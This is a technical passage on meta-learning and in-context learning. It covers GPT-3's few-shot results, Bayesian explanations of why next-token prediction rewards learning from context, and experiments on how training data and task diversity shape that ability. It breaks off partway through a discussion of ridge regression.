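The reward in the bandit experiments has no term for learning or exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which follows this line of work up to a much larger DeepMind agent, notes that the need to explore is implicit in maximising reward over several attempts at the same problem. The ability was therefore not in the objective under a strict reading of the definition, though in substance it nearly was. With two arms whose chances change from problem to problem, every expected win above 50 in 100 comes from using what earlier pulls revealed, so the total reward was in effect a measure of learning. MAML's objective clearly includes learning, because its loss is calculated using the adapted weights.

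Both groups arranged their data, generating thousands of related problems so that what worked on one would not simply carry over to the next. The main reason to resist the word "spontaneous" is that someone has to build this series of tasks, which Botvinick lists as a mere condition.

The record is mixed on whether these results were expected. Botvinick was recalling his sense of magic four years later. When the group published in 2016, they presented their work as an extension of a 2001 method, in which Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks on series of related functions, and wrote that they had anticipated the result of the Harlow experiment. They may well have been surprised earlier, but no dated forecast shows it. A better candidate for an unexpected result comes from other researchers at DeepMind, who had trained an agent to find a goal in a maze and moved the goal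 at the start of every episode. The agent needed about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. Those researchers had not described this as meta-learning, and Wang and colleagues recognised it as such afterwards. Even so, remembering the goal's location was obviously useful, because the goal moved every episode and the agent had to return to it.

The bandit network had only 48 recurrent units, so the ability did not depend on great size. Wang and colleagues did not compare architectures, and they reported no curve of performance against network size that could show whether a larger network's behavior was predictable.

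## Few-shot prompting in GPT-3: what was found and what was expected

Duan and colleagues generated the bandit problems on which their RL² network learned to learn. Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 resembled RL² in structure, because both adapt through their activations while the weights stay fixed, but they generated no tasks for GPT-3 and used ordinary training on text as the outer loop. They suggested that a large enough body of text already contains a broad range of tasks, and they set out to measure how much a model trained on it gains from examples in its prompt.

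### Eight models, one training recipe

The team trained eight models, ranging from 125 million weights to 175 billion. The largest is the one most people mean by "GPT-3". About three-fifths of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public scrape of the Web, and the rest from an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. All eight were trained on the same mix and amount of text and had the same context window, so differences between their scores come mainly from size.

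For each test question, the researchers drew worked examples at random from the task's training set and placed them in the prompt before the question. On multiple-choice tasks, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. On other tasks, the model wrote an answer.

More examples usually, but not always, improved performance. When a task had a separate development set, the researchers tried several numbers of examples on it and used the number that scored best. The few-shot scores for those tasks therefore depend on somewhat more labelled data than the model saw in any one prompt.

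### What the examples added

The table shows selected results for the largest model. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human translation. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA: questions in a conversation about a passage (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
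| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions: general knowledge | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| SAT analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Winograd: what a pronoun refers to | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |

The SAT questions come from an American college entrance exam. A typical one asks which of five pairs of words is related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness". Guessing would score 20 per cent, and the average college applicant scored 57, so with examples GPT-3 rose from slightly below that average to well above it.

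Some of the largest gains can't have come from new knowledge. A single example pair of sentences raised the French translation score by more than 12 points, but one pair is too little to teach a model French. On WebQuestions, the score almost tripled even though the examples answered different questions from those in the test. GPT-3 must already have had most of the relevant facts in its weights. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model was adapting to an unfamiliar style of question or expected answer.

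LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, shows this kind of adaptation more closely. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that the sentence must end there, so a language model may offer a word that would continue it. The few-shot prompts put a blank at the end of each passage, followed by an arrow and the missing word. From several of these examples, GPT-3 could infer that exactly one word should follow, but with only one example it did worse than with none. A prompt that helps a large model can also lower the accuracy of a small one. The smallest model fell from 42.7 per cent without examples to 22.0 per cent with them.

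Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. Brown and colleagues wrote that this "perhaps" showed that larger models are better meta-learners, but they warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. The WebQuestions result suggests another explanation. A larger model has more knowledge for a good prompt to bring out, so the same examples could raise its score more even if it is no better at learning from them.

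### Removing symbols from words

To separate these explanations, researchers need tasks that the model is unlikely to have met in training. Brown and colleagues devised several, and one of them gave the paper its best-known graph. They took a common word, inserted a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters, and asked for the original:

```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
```

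The largest model recovered 8.3 per cent of the words with no examples, 45.4 per cent with one, and 67.2 per cent with 100. The graph plots accuracy against the number of examples, and the curves are steeper for larger models. An instruction in plain English also helped. The next table shows the eight models' scores with 100 examples, alongside their few-shot scores on TriviaQA.

| Weights | Symbol removal, 100 examples (%) | TriviaQA, few-shot (%) |
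|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 350 million | 0.3 | 16.3 |
| 760 million | 2.2 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.2 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 6.6 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.0 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 67.2 | 71.2 |

Every model was given a hundred examples, far more than anyone needs to see what the task is, but the small models couldn't use them. The graph can't show whether they failed to work out the rule or worked it out but failed to apply it, for instance because they spelled badly.

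### Scrambled words and the case for learning

Symbol removal was one of five tasks with altered words. In the others, the model had to restore a word after the researchers had moved some letters from its beginning to its end, shuffled its inner letters, or written it backwards. They used the 10,000 most frequent English words of suitable length, and gave the following results for the largest model:

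| Task | Zero-shot (%) | One-shot (%) | 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Letters cycled ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably") | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Anagram, first and last letter fixed | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Word reversed ("stcejbo" for "objects") | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These tasks are harder for a language model than they look. GPT-3 receives tokens that cover about 0.7 of a word on average, so it must have learned which letters each token contains before it can rearrange them. The anagrams also require some search, since no fixed rule turns the scrambled letters into the answer.

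Brown and colleagues concluded that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", because it could hardly do them without examples and because such artificial tasks were unlikely to appear in the training text. They said they could not be certain of the second reason.

Neither reason is conclusive. A low zero-shot score may mean only that the instruction was unclear, and Brown and colleagues say that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard" because even people may not know what format is wanted. The claim about the training text is difficult to check. The team tried to remove test material before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they searched for overlaps afterwards and compared scores with and without the affected items.

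For most tests the difference was negligible. Among the easier anagrams, the search flagged 705 of the 10,000 items, and GPT-3 solved 76.2 per cent of those against 37.4 per cent of the rest. This gap is weak evidence of memorisation, because the flagged items were mostly palindromes and trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak", which need no unscrambling. The search was of little use for symbol removal because it ignored punctuation, so it matched ordinary words everywhere and flagged 86 per cent of the items. More importantly, a search of this kind looks only for the test items themselves, so it would miss a puzzle page with anagrams of other words, which could have taught the model what an anagram is.

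Surprisingly, no model could reverse the letters of a word, although the rule is simple and each reversed word has only one answer. Tokenization can't fully explain the failure, because it also hides the letters in the other four tasks. The failure shows that a hundred clear examples of a simple rule do not guarantee that a model can follow it.

### Invented words, and sentences that follow from others

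In another test, the researchers defined made-up words and asked GPT-3 to use them in sentences. They first gave it a definition of a "whatpu", a small furry animal, and a human-written sentence about whatpus. They then gave it five more definitions, one at a time, and it wrote a plausible sentence for each. For "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about receiving one as a gift from an uncle. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is awkward but uses a sensible past tense.

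Brown and colleagues made these examples in one sitting and left none out, but five sentences are not much evidence. They do show that the model can take a word's meaning from the prompt, since "Gigamuru" is an invented word and the weights could hold nothing about it. The task itself may have been familiar, because dictionaries and language textbooks often follow a definition with an example sentence.

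On some tasks, examples barely helped. ANLI is a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing scores about 33 per cent, and the seven smaller models stayed near that level even with examples. The largest reached 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 per cent on the test's three rounds, while the best fine-tuned model scored 48.3 per cent on the third. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, however the researchers phrased the question. They suspected that reading only from left to right puts a model at a disadvantage when it has to look back and compare two passages.

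Few-shot prompting is still in use in 2026, but its value varies with the model and the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra, told to answer without explanation, scored above 80 per cent with 32 examples on a task that involves tracking positions in a graph. Models that reason before answering may need examples less. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) reports that one example per difficulty level improved the rank correlation for ordering texts by 0.080 when models scored them directly, and by 0.016 when they reasoned natively. Examples can also make results worse. In *BuildArena* (2025), two models did worse at an open-ended construction task when given a strong sample design, apparently because they copied it.

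### Neither learning nor recognition

Despite their conclusion about scrambled words, Brown and colleagues did not claim to know whether GPT-3 generally learns tasks from its prompt or recognises them from training. They listed this uncertainty as a limitation.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes a range of possibilities for what GPT-3 does with the examples in a prompt. At one end, the training text contains demonstrations just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognises a task it knows in a different format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the other end, it learns an entirely new skill. The paper suggests that GPT-3's place on this range may differ from task to task. Translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining", whereas unscrambling words and defining nonsense words seemed especially likely to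 be new skills. According to the paper, it is also unclear how much people learn from scratch when they are shown a few examples.

This neutrality was reasonable, because simply adding examples and measuring the rise in score can't distinguish between the two. Researchers have since designed tests that can, for example by giving the examples wrong labels.

### What the builders expected

Brown and colleagues write in the GPT-3 paper that they trained such a large model to test whether in-context learning improves with size. Language models had grown from 100 million weights to 17 billion in about two years, and each increase had improved their text or their performance on tasks. Earlier research had also found that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and that lower loss goes with better results on many tasks. Brown and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning might improve with size as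 well, because it involves absorbing many skills into the weights.

The last step of this argument supports recognition better than learning. If a larger model stores more skills, there are more skills for a prompt to trigger, and few-shot scores should rise. But this does not imply that a larger model will be better at learning a rule it has not stored. If GPT-3 really learned from its prompt how to remove symbols, the argument gave little reason to expect that.

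The hypothesis also appeared with the results, so on its own it is weak evidence of what anyone believed beforehand. The paper's list of contributions credits two authors, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains", but gives neither a date nor a figure. The amount of computation used is indirect evidence of what OpenAI expected. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day), compared with tens for GPT-2. OpenAI evidently expected some benefit from this, though a lower loss and better writing might have been reason enough.

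The GPT-2 paper is better evidence because it came a year earlier. Radford and colleagues described their tests as zero-shot, but in two of them they put worked examples in the prompt. For translation, they gave GPT-2 pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, to help it infer what they wanted. It scored 5 BLEU into French, slightly worse than replacing each word from an automatically compiled dictionary, and 11.5 into English. For Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had put to a search engine, they included sample questions with short answers. GPT-2 got 4.1 per cent right. (Alec Radford, the lead author, tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14, though a footnote generously counts 17.)

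Radford and colleagues reported surprise at how well GPT-2 translated from French, because they had filtered non-English pages out of the training text and a check found only 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes. They did not comment on the model's ability to use the example pairs. They also did not report scores without the pairs, so their results do not show how much the examples contributed.

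They made that comparison only for a different kind of cue. When they added "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often introduces a summary, after a news article, GPT-2's summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 15.0 without it. They concluded that words in the prompt can call up a particular behaviour. So by 2019 they knew that a prompt could direct a language model to a task, and they were already using examples to do this.

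Brown and colleagues cited the 4 per cent on Natural Questions as evidence that meta-learning, their name for the whole process, "clearly requires substantial improvement" before it could be practical. GPT-3 scored 29.9 per cent on the same set with examples and 14.6 per cent without. They had hoped for an improvement of this kind, but neither paper contains a forecast of its size.

### GPT-3 and the four senses

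GPT-3's training objective did not include in-context learning. The loss weighted every token equally, whether it belonged to an answer that followed a series of examples or to any other text. Brown and colleagues listed this equal weighting as a limitation. But they hoped that training on this loss would improve in-context learning, and they built the largest model partly to find out whether it would.

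Nobody arranged the training data for in-context learning either, with one partial exception. When documents were shorter than the context window, the training program packed several into one sequence, separated by a marker from which the model could learn that they were unrelated. In meta-training, by contrast, the items in a sequence belong to the same task. The exception is GPT-2's dataset, which Radford and colleagues had gathered partly because it contained natural demonstrations of tasks. An enlarged version made up 22 per cent of GPT-3's training mix. The program that filtered Common Crawl also used the original dataset as its example of good text, so their choice influenced much of the remaining data.

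GPT-3's developers had already seen a weak form of in-context learning in GPT-2, so the ability did not surprise them, although its extent may have.

How well the smaller models' scores predicted the largest model's few-shot performance depends on the task. On TriviaQA, few-shot scores climbed steadily through all eight sizes, so the first seven could have been used to estimate the eighth fairly well. On three-digit addition, the model with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10 per cent right and the model with 175 billion got 80 per cent, a jump that the smaller models' scores gave little reason to expect.

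## Why predicting the next token can reward learning from context

Nobody built in-context learning into GPT-3's training, but its use of examples has a possible explanation: on text with a certain structure, a predictor can't reach the lowest loss without learning from context. The argument has four premises:

1. Training sequences come from many different sources, and the predictor cannot observe which source produced the current one.
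2. The earlier tokens of a sequence carry information about its source.
3. A predictor that uses this information has a lower average loss than one that ignores it.
4. Training changes the weights so as to lower the loss.

If all four are true, training favours weights that make the predictor adapt to the current source as it processes the text. A source might be a particular writer, a type of document, or a rule that links questions to answers. Rohin Shah applied the same reasoning to bandits.

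### Coins with an unknown bias

Suppose a program produces sequences of coin flips. For each sequence it picks a new coin, whose chance of heads *θ* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and flips that coin repeatedly. A network reads the flips one at a time and predicts the probability that the next flip is heads.

Before the first flip, the best forecast is 1/2. After *n* flips with *h* heads, some coins fit the record better than others. If the predictor weights every possible coin by the probability it gives to the flips so far, the forecast works out as

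*p*(heads) = ∫ *θ*^(*h*+1) (1 − *θ*)^(*n*−*h*) d*θ* / ∫ *θ*^*h* (1 − *θ*)^(*n*−*h*) d*θ* = (*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After a single head, the forecast for another is 2/3. After nine heads and one tail it is 10/12.

With logarithms to base 2, which give the loss in bits, the expected loss of this rule falls as the sequence goes on:

| Flips already seen | Expected loss on the next flip (bits) |
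|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.874 |
| 5 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.777 |
| Unlimited | 0.721 |

In the second row, the rule gives a probability of 2/3 to a repeat of the first flip. A repeat happens two times in three, so the expected loss is −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3), or about 0.918. The last row is the average loss of someone who knows each coin's exact bias, and it stays above zero because the flips are still random.

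A predictor that makes the same forecast for every sequence can't get its average loss below 1 bit per flip, because heads and tails are equally common over all the coins. The weights can't store the right bias either, because each sequence uses a new coin. A network trained only to predict these flips can therefore approach the lowest loss only by approximating the rule, which means estimating the current coin's bias from the earlier flips in the context.

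Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, trained a small recurrent network of 20 LSTM cells on 100,000 sequences of ten coin flips. To follow the rule, a predictor needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails, so heads followed by tails should leave it in the same state as tails followed by heads. When the researchers plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions, they found a grid that closely resembled the one predicted by theory for the two counts, although nobody had programmed the network to count. They cautioned that another training run could produce a different arrangement of states, and that there is no theoretical guarantee for sequences longer than those in training.

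### From coins to any set of sources

The same result holds far beyond coins. Let *s* stand for a source and *p*(*s*) for the share of training sequences that it produces. The predictor with the lowest average loss gives the next token the probability

*p*(next | past) = Σₛ *p*(*s* | past) *p*(next | *s*, past)

The predictor that minimizes the expected loss is Bayesian. It averages the best forecast for each source, weighted by the probability of that source given the tokens so far. The weights begin at the prior probabilities *p*(*s*), and each new token shifts them towards the sources that made that token likely. Ortega and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible network with a memory will approximate this predictor if training reaches the minimum of the loss.

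The proof is short. Let *p*(*x*) be the overall probability of a sequence *x*, with all the sources taken together, and *q*(*x*) the probability that some other predictor gives it. The other predictor's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

Σₓ *p*(*x*) log( *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) )

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that a network that reaches the minimum must therefore make the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture, even though its weights are frozen. The result concerns only predictions, so the network needn't contain a list of sources or calculate their probabilities, just as the predictor of coin flips needs only two counts.

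Not knowing the source adds little to the total prediction loss. Suppose there are 1,024 equally common sources. The mixture gives any sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that its true source gives it, so its total loss over the sequence is at most 10 bits higher than that of a predictor given the source from the start. This limit is the same whether the sequence has a hundred tokens or a million.

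*Meta-learned models of cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a network can combine knowledge stored in its weights with information from the context. A biologist has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long, and wants to predict the length of the next. Across species, the mean length averages 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2. The three insects average 14.3 centimetres, but the Bayesian forecast is about 13.8, because species that large are uncommon. A network trained on many species can store the variation between species in its weights, so it needs the context only to estimate the size of this one. When Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this problem, its forecasts closely resembled those from the exact calculation.

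### Prompts that do not look like documents

Few-shot prompts are harder to explain than the coin flips. The flips in a test sequence come from the same process as the flips in training, whereas a prompt is an unusual kind of text. Xie and colleagues give the example of short biographies, which typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt might instead read "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". Going from "German" to another person's name is improbable in a biography, so even a perfect predictor of biographies might treat the prompt as some other kind of document.

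To find out when the inference is still right despite these jumps, they built a simple model of text. Each document has a hidden concept, such as "biography", which fixes the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among unobserved states and emits a token from each. A prompt consists of examples that share one concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break.

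Each example changes the weight of every rival concept *θ* relative to the right one, *θ**. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept wins if, for every rival,

Σⱼ KLⱼ(*θ** ‖ *θ*) > *ε*(start) + *ε*(delimiter)

The left side is the total evidence that the tokens of one example give, on average, for the right concept over the rival. The right side is an upper limit on the misleading evidence from the way each example starts and from the join before it. If each example supplied 3 units of good evidence, and its start and the join before it supplied at most 2 units of misleading evidence, a rival's relative weight would fall on average by a factor of at least *e* per example, or about 150 over five examples. As the number of examples grows, the predictor's answer becomes the best one under the right concept. Longer examples help because the words of the input also carry evidence about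 the concept.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The model must reproduce the training distribution exactly, and the prompt's concept must be among those in training. The delimiter must not be much more typical of one concept than of another. Under the prompt's concept, any hidden state must be able to follow any other, so that the jumps are possible, though unlikely. Web text is not a mixture of hidden Markov models, so the proof is best read as showing that ordinary coherence within documents can be enough for few-shot prompting to work.

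Xie and colleagues also trained real networks on artificial text of this kind, about 10 million tokens from five concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs answered more accurately when prompts had more examples or longer ones. Three changes removed the effect. Extra examples did not help networks trained on only one concept, presumably because there was nothing to infer. Networks trained on text with random transitions, which contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, did not learn from examples either. Networks trained on the original five concepts failed on prompts from five new ones.

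In some settings, the networks did worse with one or a few examples than with none, then recovered as more examples were added. Xie's group suggest that the prompt's unnatural format hurts performance at first, until the evidence from the examples outweighs it. GPT-3 showed the same pattern on LAMBADA.

### With a finite amount of training

Later theorists have dropped some of these assumptions. According to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, one of them separated the error of the best predictor into a part that comes from learning across tasks and a part that comes from learning within a task. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, make a related division for trained models. In their setting, each prompt contains pairs of numbers (*x*, *y*) that follow an unknown function with some noise, and the function comes from one of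 several families, such as straight lines or curves. For squared error, they show that

total error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal Bayesian prediction, and more training can shrink it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor, given the examples, and only a longer context can reduce it.

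If training uses *N* prompts with *p* examples each, the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

*m*^(−2*α*/*d*) + *m*/(*pN*) + 1/*N*

apart from logarithmic factors. Here *m* is the number of features the network computes from each example, *d* is the number of values in an example, and *α* describes how smoothly the ideal prediction varies with the examples. Longer training prompts reduce only the middle term. The last term depends on the number of prompts, and since each prompt has its own function, a network that has practised on too few functions can't make up for it with more examples of each. The posterior variance behaves differently. Doubt about which family the function belongs to falls exponentially with each example in the context, and what remains is the difficulty of pinning down one function within the family.

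Their experiments used a transformer like GPT-2 and two families of functions, so they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly. A formula with both *N* and *p* accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the Bayes gap, while formulas with only one of them accounted for 3 per cent or less. After enough training, the transformer stayed close to the ideal predictor, and within a few examples the transformer also came close to a predictor given the family in advance.

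The result is narrower than the word "provably" in the title suggests. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, and to curve-fitting rather than text. They show that a limited amount of data need not prevent a good approximation, but they assume that training finds the weights with the lowest error on the training prompts.

### Ordinary language as a source of practice

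Real text has no program choosing a coin or a concept for each document. Lampinen and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require one. Let *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ be the observations up to time *t*, and *π** the best possible policy for choosing predictions, given what it can see. Context matters in a set of sequences when

E[ *L*( *π**(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ) ) ] < E[ *L*( *π**(*o*ₜ, *t*) ) ]

The left side is the expected loss of the best policy that sees everything so far, and the right side is the expected loss of the best policy that sees only the current observation and its position in the sequence. The second policy is given the position so that the test excludes sequences that are the same every time, which can be predicted from position alone. The coins pass the test at the third flip, where the expected loss is 0.874 bits with both earlier flips and 0.918 bits with only the latest. A single coin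 of known bias fails because past flips don't help predict the next one. Lampinen and colleagues propose that any set of sequences that passes will give rise to some in-context learning in the broad sense.

In ordinary prose, earlier words often help predict later ones. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A mention of a river makes one sense of "bank" more likely. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the verb "feed" is plural to agree with "Boys", four words earlier. Simple recurrent networks could already handle such sentences in 1991. An article that opens with prehistoric art will probably stay near that subject.

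Among the everyday dependencies in text, parallel sentences most resemble few-shot prompts. After "Alex has a pet snake", the words "Blake has a pet" are likely to be followed by another animal. A prompt with worked examples is a longer series of such parallels, in which each line relates an input to an output in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that in-context learning in the narrow sense may come from these everyday dependencies, and that a network might reuse the circuits it forms for simple repetition for more complex patterns. The examples alone can't confirm this hypothesis.

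One could object that the broad definition alone makes the conclusion true. Hardly anyone doubts that words depend on earlier words, and if every use of that dependence counts as in-context learning, next-token prediction obviously produces it. Even an n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words using counts of how often they occurred together, would qualify.

Lampinen and colleagues raise this objection and are sympathetic to it. They reply that a model has learned something if it reads a truly new definition and then uses it to answer questions. They see only a small step from that to a model that reads about a new character and works out whom a later "she" refers to. This is a reasonable defence of the word "learning", but it does not explain GPT-3's abilities, because an n-gram model also gains from context and yet cannot unscramble words after reading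 examples, as GPT-3 can. Lampinen and colleagues accept that training on such sequences does not guarantee any particular kind of generalisable in-context learning. They think researchers should study how far each kind extends to new information, formats and uses.

### Do the premises hold?

Ortega and colleagues argued that the data need not come from varied sources, because even a single endless stream can provide a series of tasks. A network with limited memory must return to some memory state again and again. If the stream is cut at each return, every piece begins with the same memory, but the world is often in a different condition, much as each sequence of flips begins with a new coin. They called the result "spontaneous meta-learning" and warned that developers could not easily control what a network would learn this way. Their argument doesn't show that the pieces provide tasks worth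 learning, and it made no forecast about language models or their size. But it was published a year before the GPT-3 paper, so the idea that a network might learn to learn without a purpose-built set of tasks was already in print.

Earlier tokens usually carry some information about the source, but the amount matters. Suppose that half the coins have a 50 per cent chance of heads and the other half 51 per cent. A predictor given the coin's identity would reduce its average loss by only about 0.00007 bits per flip. This example satisfies all the premises, yet the reward for learning from context is so small that training might never produce that ability.

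The argument so far describes the best possible predictor, and its weakest step is the assumption that training finds that predictor, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Some tasks make the search easier than others. Ten coin flips can come in 1,024 different orders, but a predictor needs to distinguish only 11 possible numbers of heads. If the order always matters, the number of histories to distinguish grows exponentially with their length. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees training will find the best predictor, although they note that networks trained on problems like the insect example often come close in practice. Most of that evidence comes from tasks small enough for researchers to calculate the right answer, and later experiments found that transformers departed from the Bayesian optimum as the number of training tasks grew.

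Two networks that predict text about equally well can differ considerably in how well they learn from a prompt. Xie and colleagues compared a 16-layer transformer with an LSTM that had a quarter as many weights, using artificial text with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. With 64 examples in the prompt, the transformer answered 84.7 per cent of questions correctly and the LSTM 95.8 per cent, although the LSTM's loss on held-out text was slightly higher (1.35 against 1.33). They suspect that the LSTM did better because it resembles a hidden Markov model more closely.

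### Which tasks?

A perfect predictor is perfect only for its training distribution. The average loss places no constraint on sequences that never occur in training and very little on rare ones, and many few-shot prompts are rare text. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this limit with coins. A network trained on coins of every bias can adapt to a coin of bias 0.2, even if that exact bias never came up in training, because the coin belongs to the family it was trained on. It can't adapt fully to a new set of coins in which half have a bias of 0.2 and half 0.8. Flips in the prompt can move its estimate towards either value, but no series of flips will make it treat 0.2 and 0.8 as the only possible biases. Further training of the weights can make it do so.

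The theory gives no reason to expect success on a task unlike anything in training. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which tasks those are for the largest models, because nobody can write down the distribution behind the models' training text. GPT-3 learned to remove stray symbols from words but could not learn to reverse words. Its developers could have predicted either result from the Bayesian argument only if they had known how much the training text rewarded each skill and whether the model would acquire it during training.

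## Which training data and architectures produce in-context learning

The Bayesian argument does not settle what a network learns when it could lower its loss either by memorising answers or by reading them from the context. Researchers have investigated this by changing one property of the training data at a time. Chan and colleagues did the best-known experiments of this kind, on transformers with fewer than a million weights.

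### Characters whose labels never change

The training data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn 20 times. A training sequence consisted of eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the network had to predict. Only the prediction for the query image counted towards the loss. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed either by using the context or by memorising each character's label. Santoro and colleagues had reshuffled the labels between episodes, which forced their network to use the context.

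In the "bursty" sequences, three of the eight images showed the same character as the query, so the network could either recall the label or copy it from the context. Three more showed a second character, which stopped the network from succeeding by naming the most common label. In the other sequences, the researchers drew all the images at random, so the context rarely held the answer.

In the test of in-context learning, the context held four images each of two new characters, randomly labelled 0 and 1, so guessing between the two labels would be right half the time. In the test of in-weights learning, only the weights could supply the answer, and a guess would usually have a 1 in 1,600 chance of being right.

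The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the transformers learned in context and the worse they remembered labels. In some runs, in-context learning faded as training continued. The transformers did only slightly better on familiar characters with reassigned labels than on new characters, which is good evidence that they were not just retrieving associations from training.

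In-context learning also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, with 90 per cent of sequences bursty, but memory for labels got worse. This was partly because each character appeared less often in the larger set, but memorisation was slower even after the same number of exposures per character. Rotating and mirroring the images raised the number of characters to 12,800 and improved in-context learning further. Some of that gain may have come from symmetrical characters, which look the same after rotation and so had more than one label.

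Chan and colleagues tested the effect of multiple labels separately. They gave each character several possible labels, picked one at random for each sequence, and used it throughout. Words behave somewhat like this, since a writer who uses "bank" for the side of a river seldom switches to the financial meaning in the same article. More labels per character led to more in-context learning.

The researchers were surprised that variation within a character helped in-context learning. The networks learned less in context when a character was always the same image than when the researchers added random noise to it or used all 20 drawings of it. Variation made the images harder to recognise, but it interfered with memorising more than with learning from context.

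These results have a common explanation. A network that memorises must store information about every character, whereas one procedure for finding a matching image and copying its label works for all of them. Anything that makes memorising harder, such as more characters or less stable labels, makes the procedure more useful by comparison. Hubinger and colleagues' toy formula gives the same result, because each task gets less training when there are more tasks.

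### Common words and rare ones

Large language models both remember facts and learn from their prompts, but in these experiments more of one kind of learning meant less of the other. Chan and colleagues suspected that this was because they had made every character equally common. In a language, a few words are very frequent and most are rare, roughly according to Zipf's law:

*p*(item of rank *r*) ∝ 1 / *r*^*α*

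With *α* = 0, all items are equally common. With *α* = 1 and 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29 per cent of all draws, and thousands of others hardly ever appear.

At *α* = 0, the transformers learned in context but did not memorise labels. As *α* rose, they got better at remembering the ten most common characters and worse at learning in context. At *α* = 1, they did well at both. At *α* = 3, three characters made up 97 per cent of the data, and memory declined even for the ten most common. The transformers did not memorise the rare characters at any value of *α*.

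Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and say that the best value may differ under other training conditions. The main test also overstates how well the two abilities coexisted, because it compared only the probabilities of the two labels in the context. When the *α* = 1 networks could choose among all the labels they had learned, they were less likely to choose one from the context, though their accuracy stayed above chance.

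### How many tasks are enough

In the Omniglot experiments, the number of characters served as a rough measure of variety. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, counted tasks directly. Each of their tasks was a hidden list *w* of eight numbers. An example consisted of eight random inputs *x* and the output

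*y* = *w* · *x* + noise

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A transformer saw up to 16 examples of one task and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew *M* tasks at random, trained the network only on those, and then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

They could calculate the best possible predictor for each situation. If only the *M* training tasks can occur, the best method is to average them, giving the most weight to those that fit the examples:

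*ŵ* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *e*^(−*E*ᵢ/2*σ*²) / Σᵢ *e*^(−*E*ᵢ/2*σ*²)

Here *E*ᵢ is the sum of squared errors that task *i* makes on the examples, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. If any *w* can occur, the best method is ridge regression, which fits *w* to the examples while keeping its entries small:

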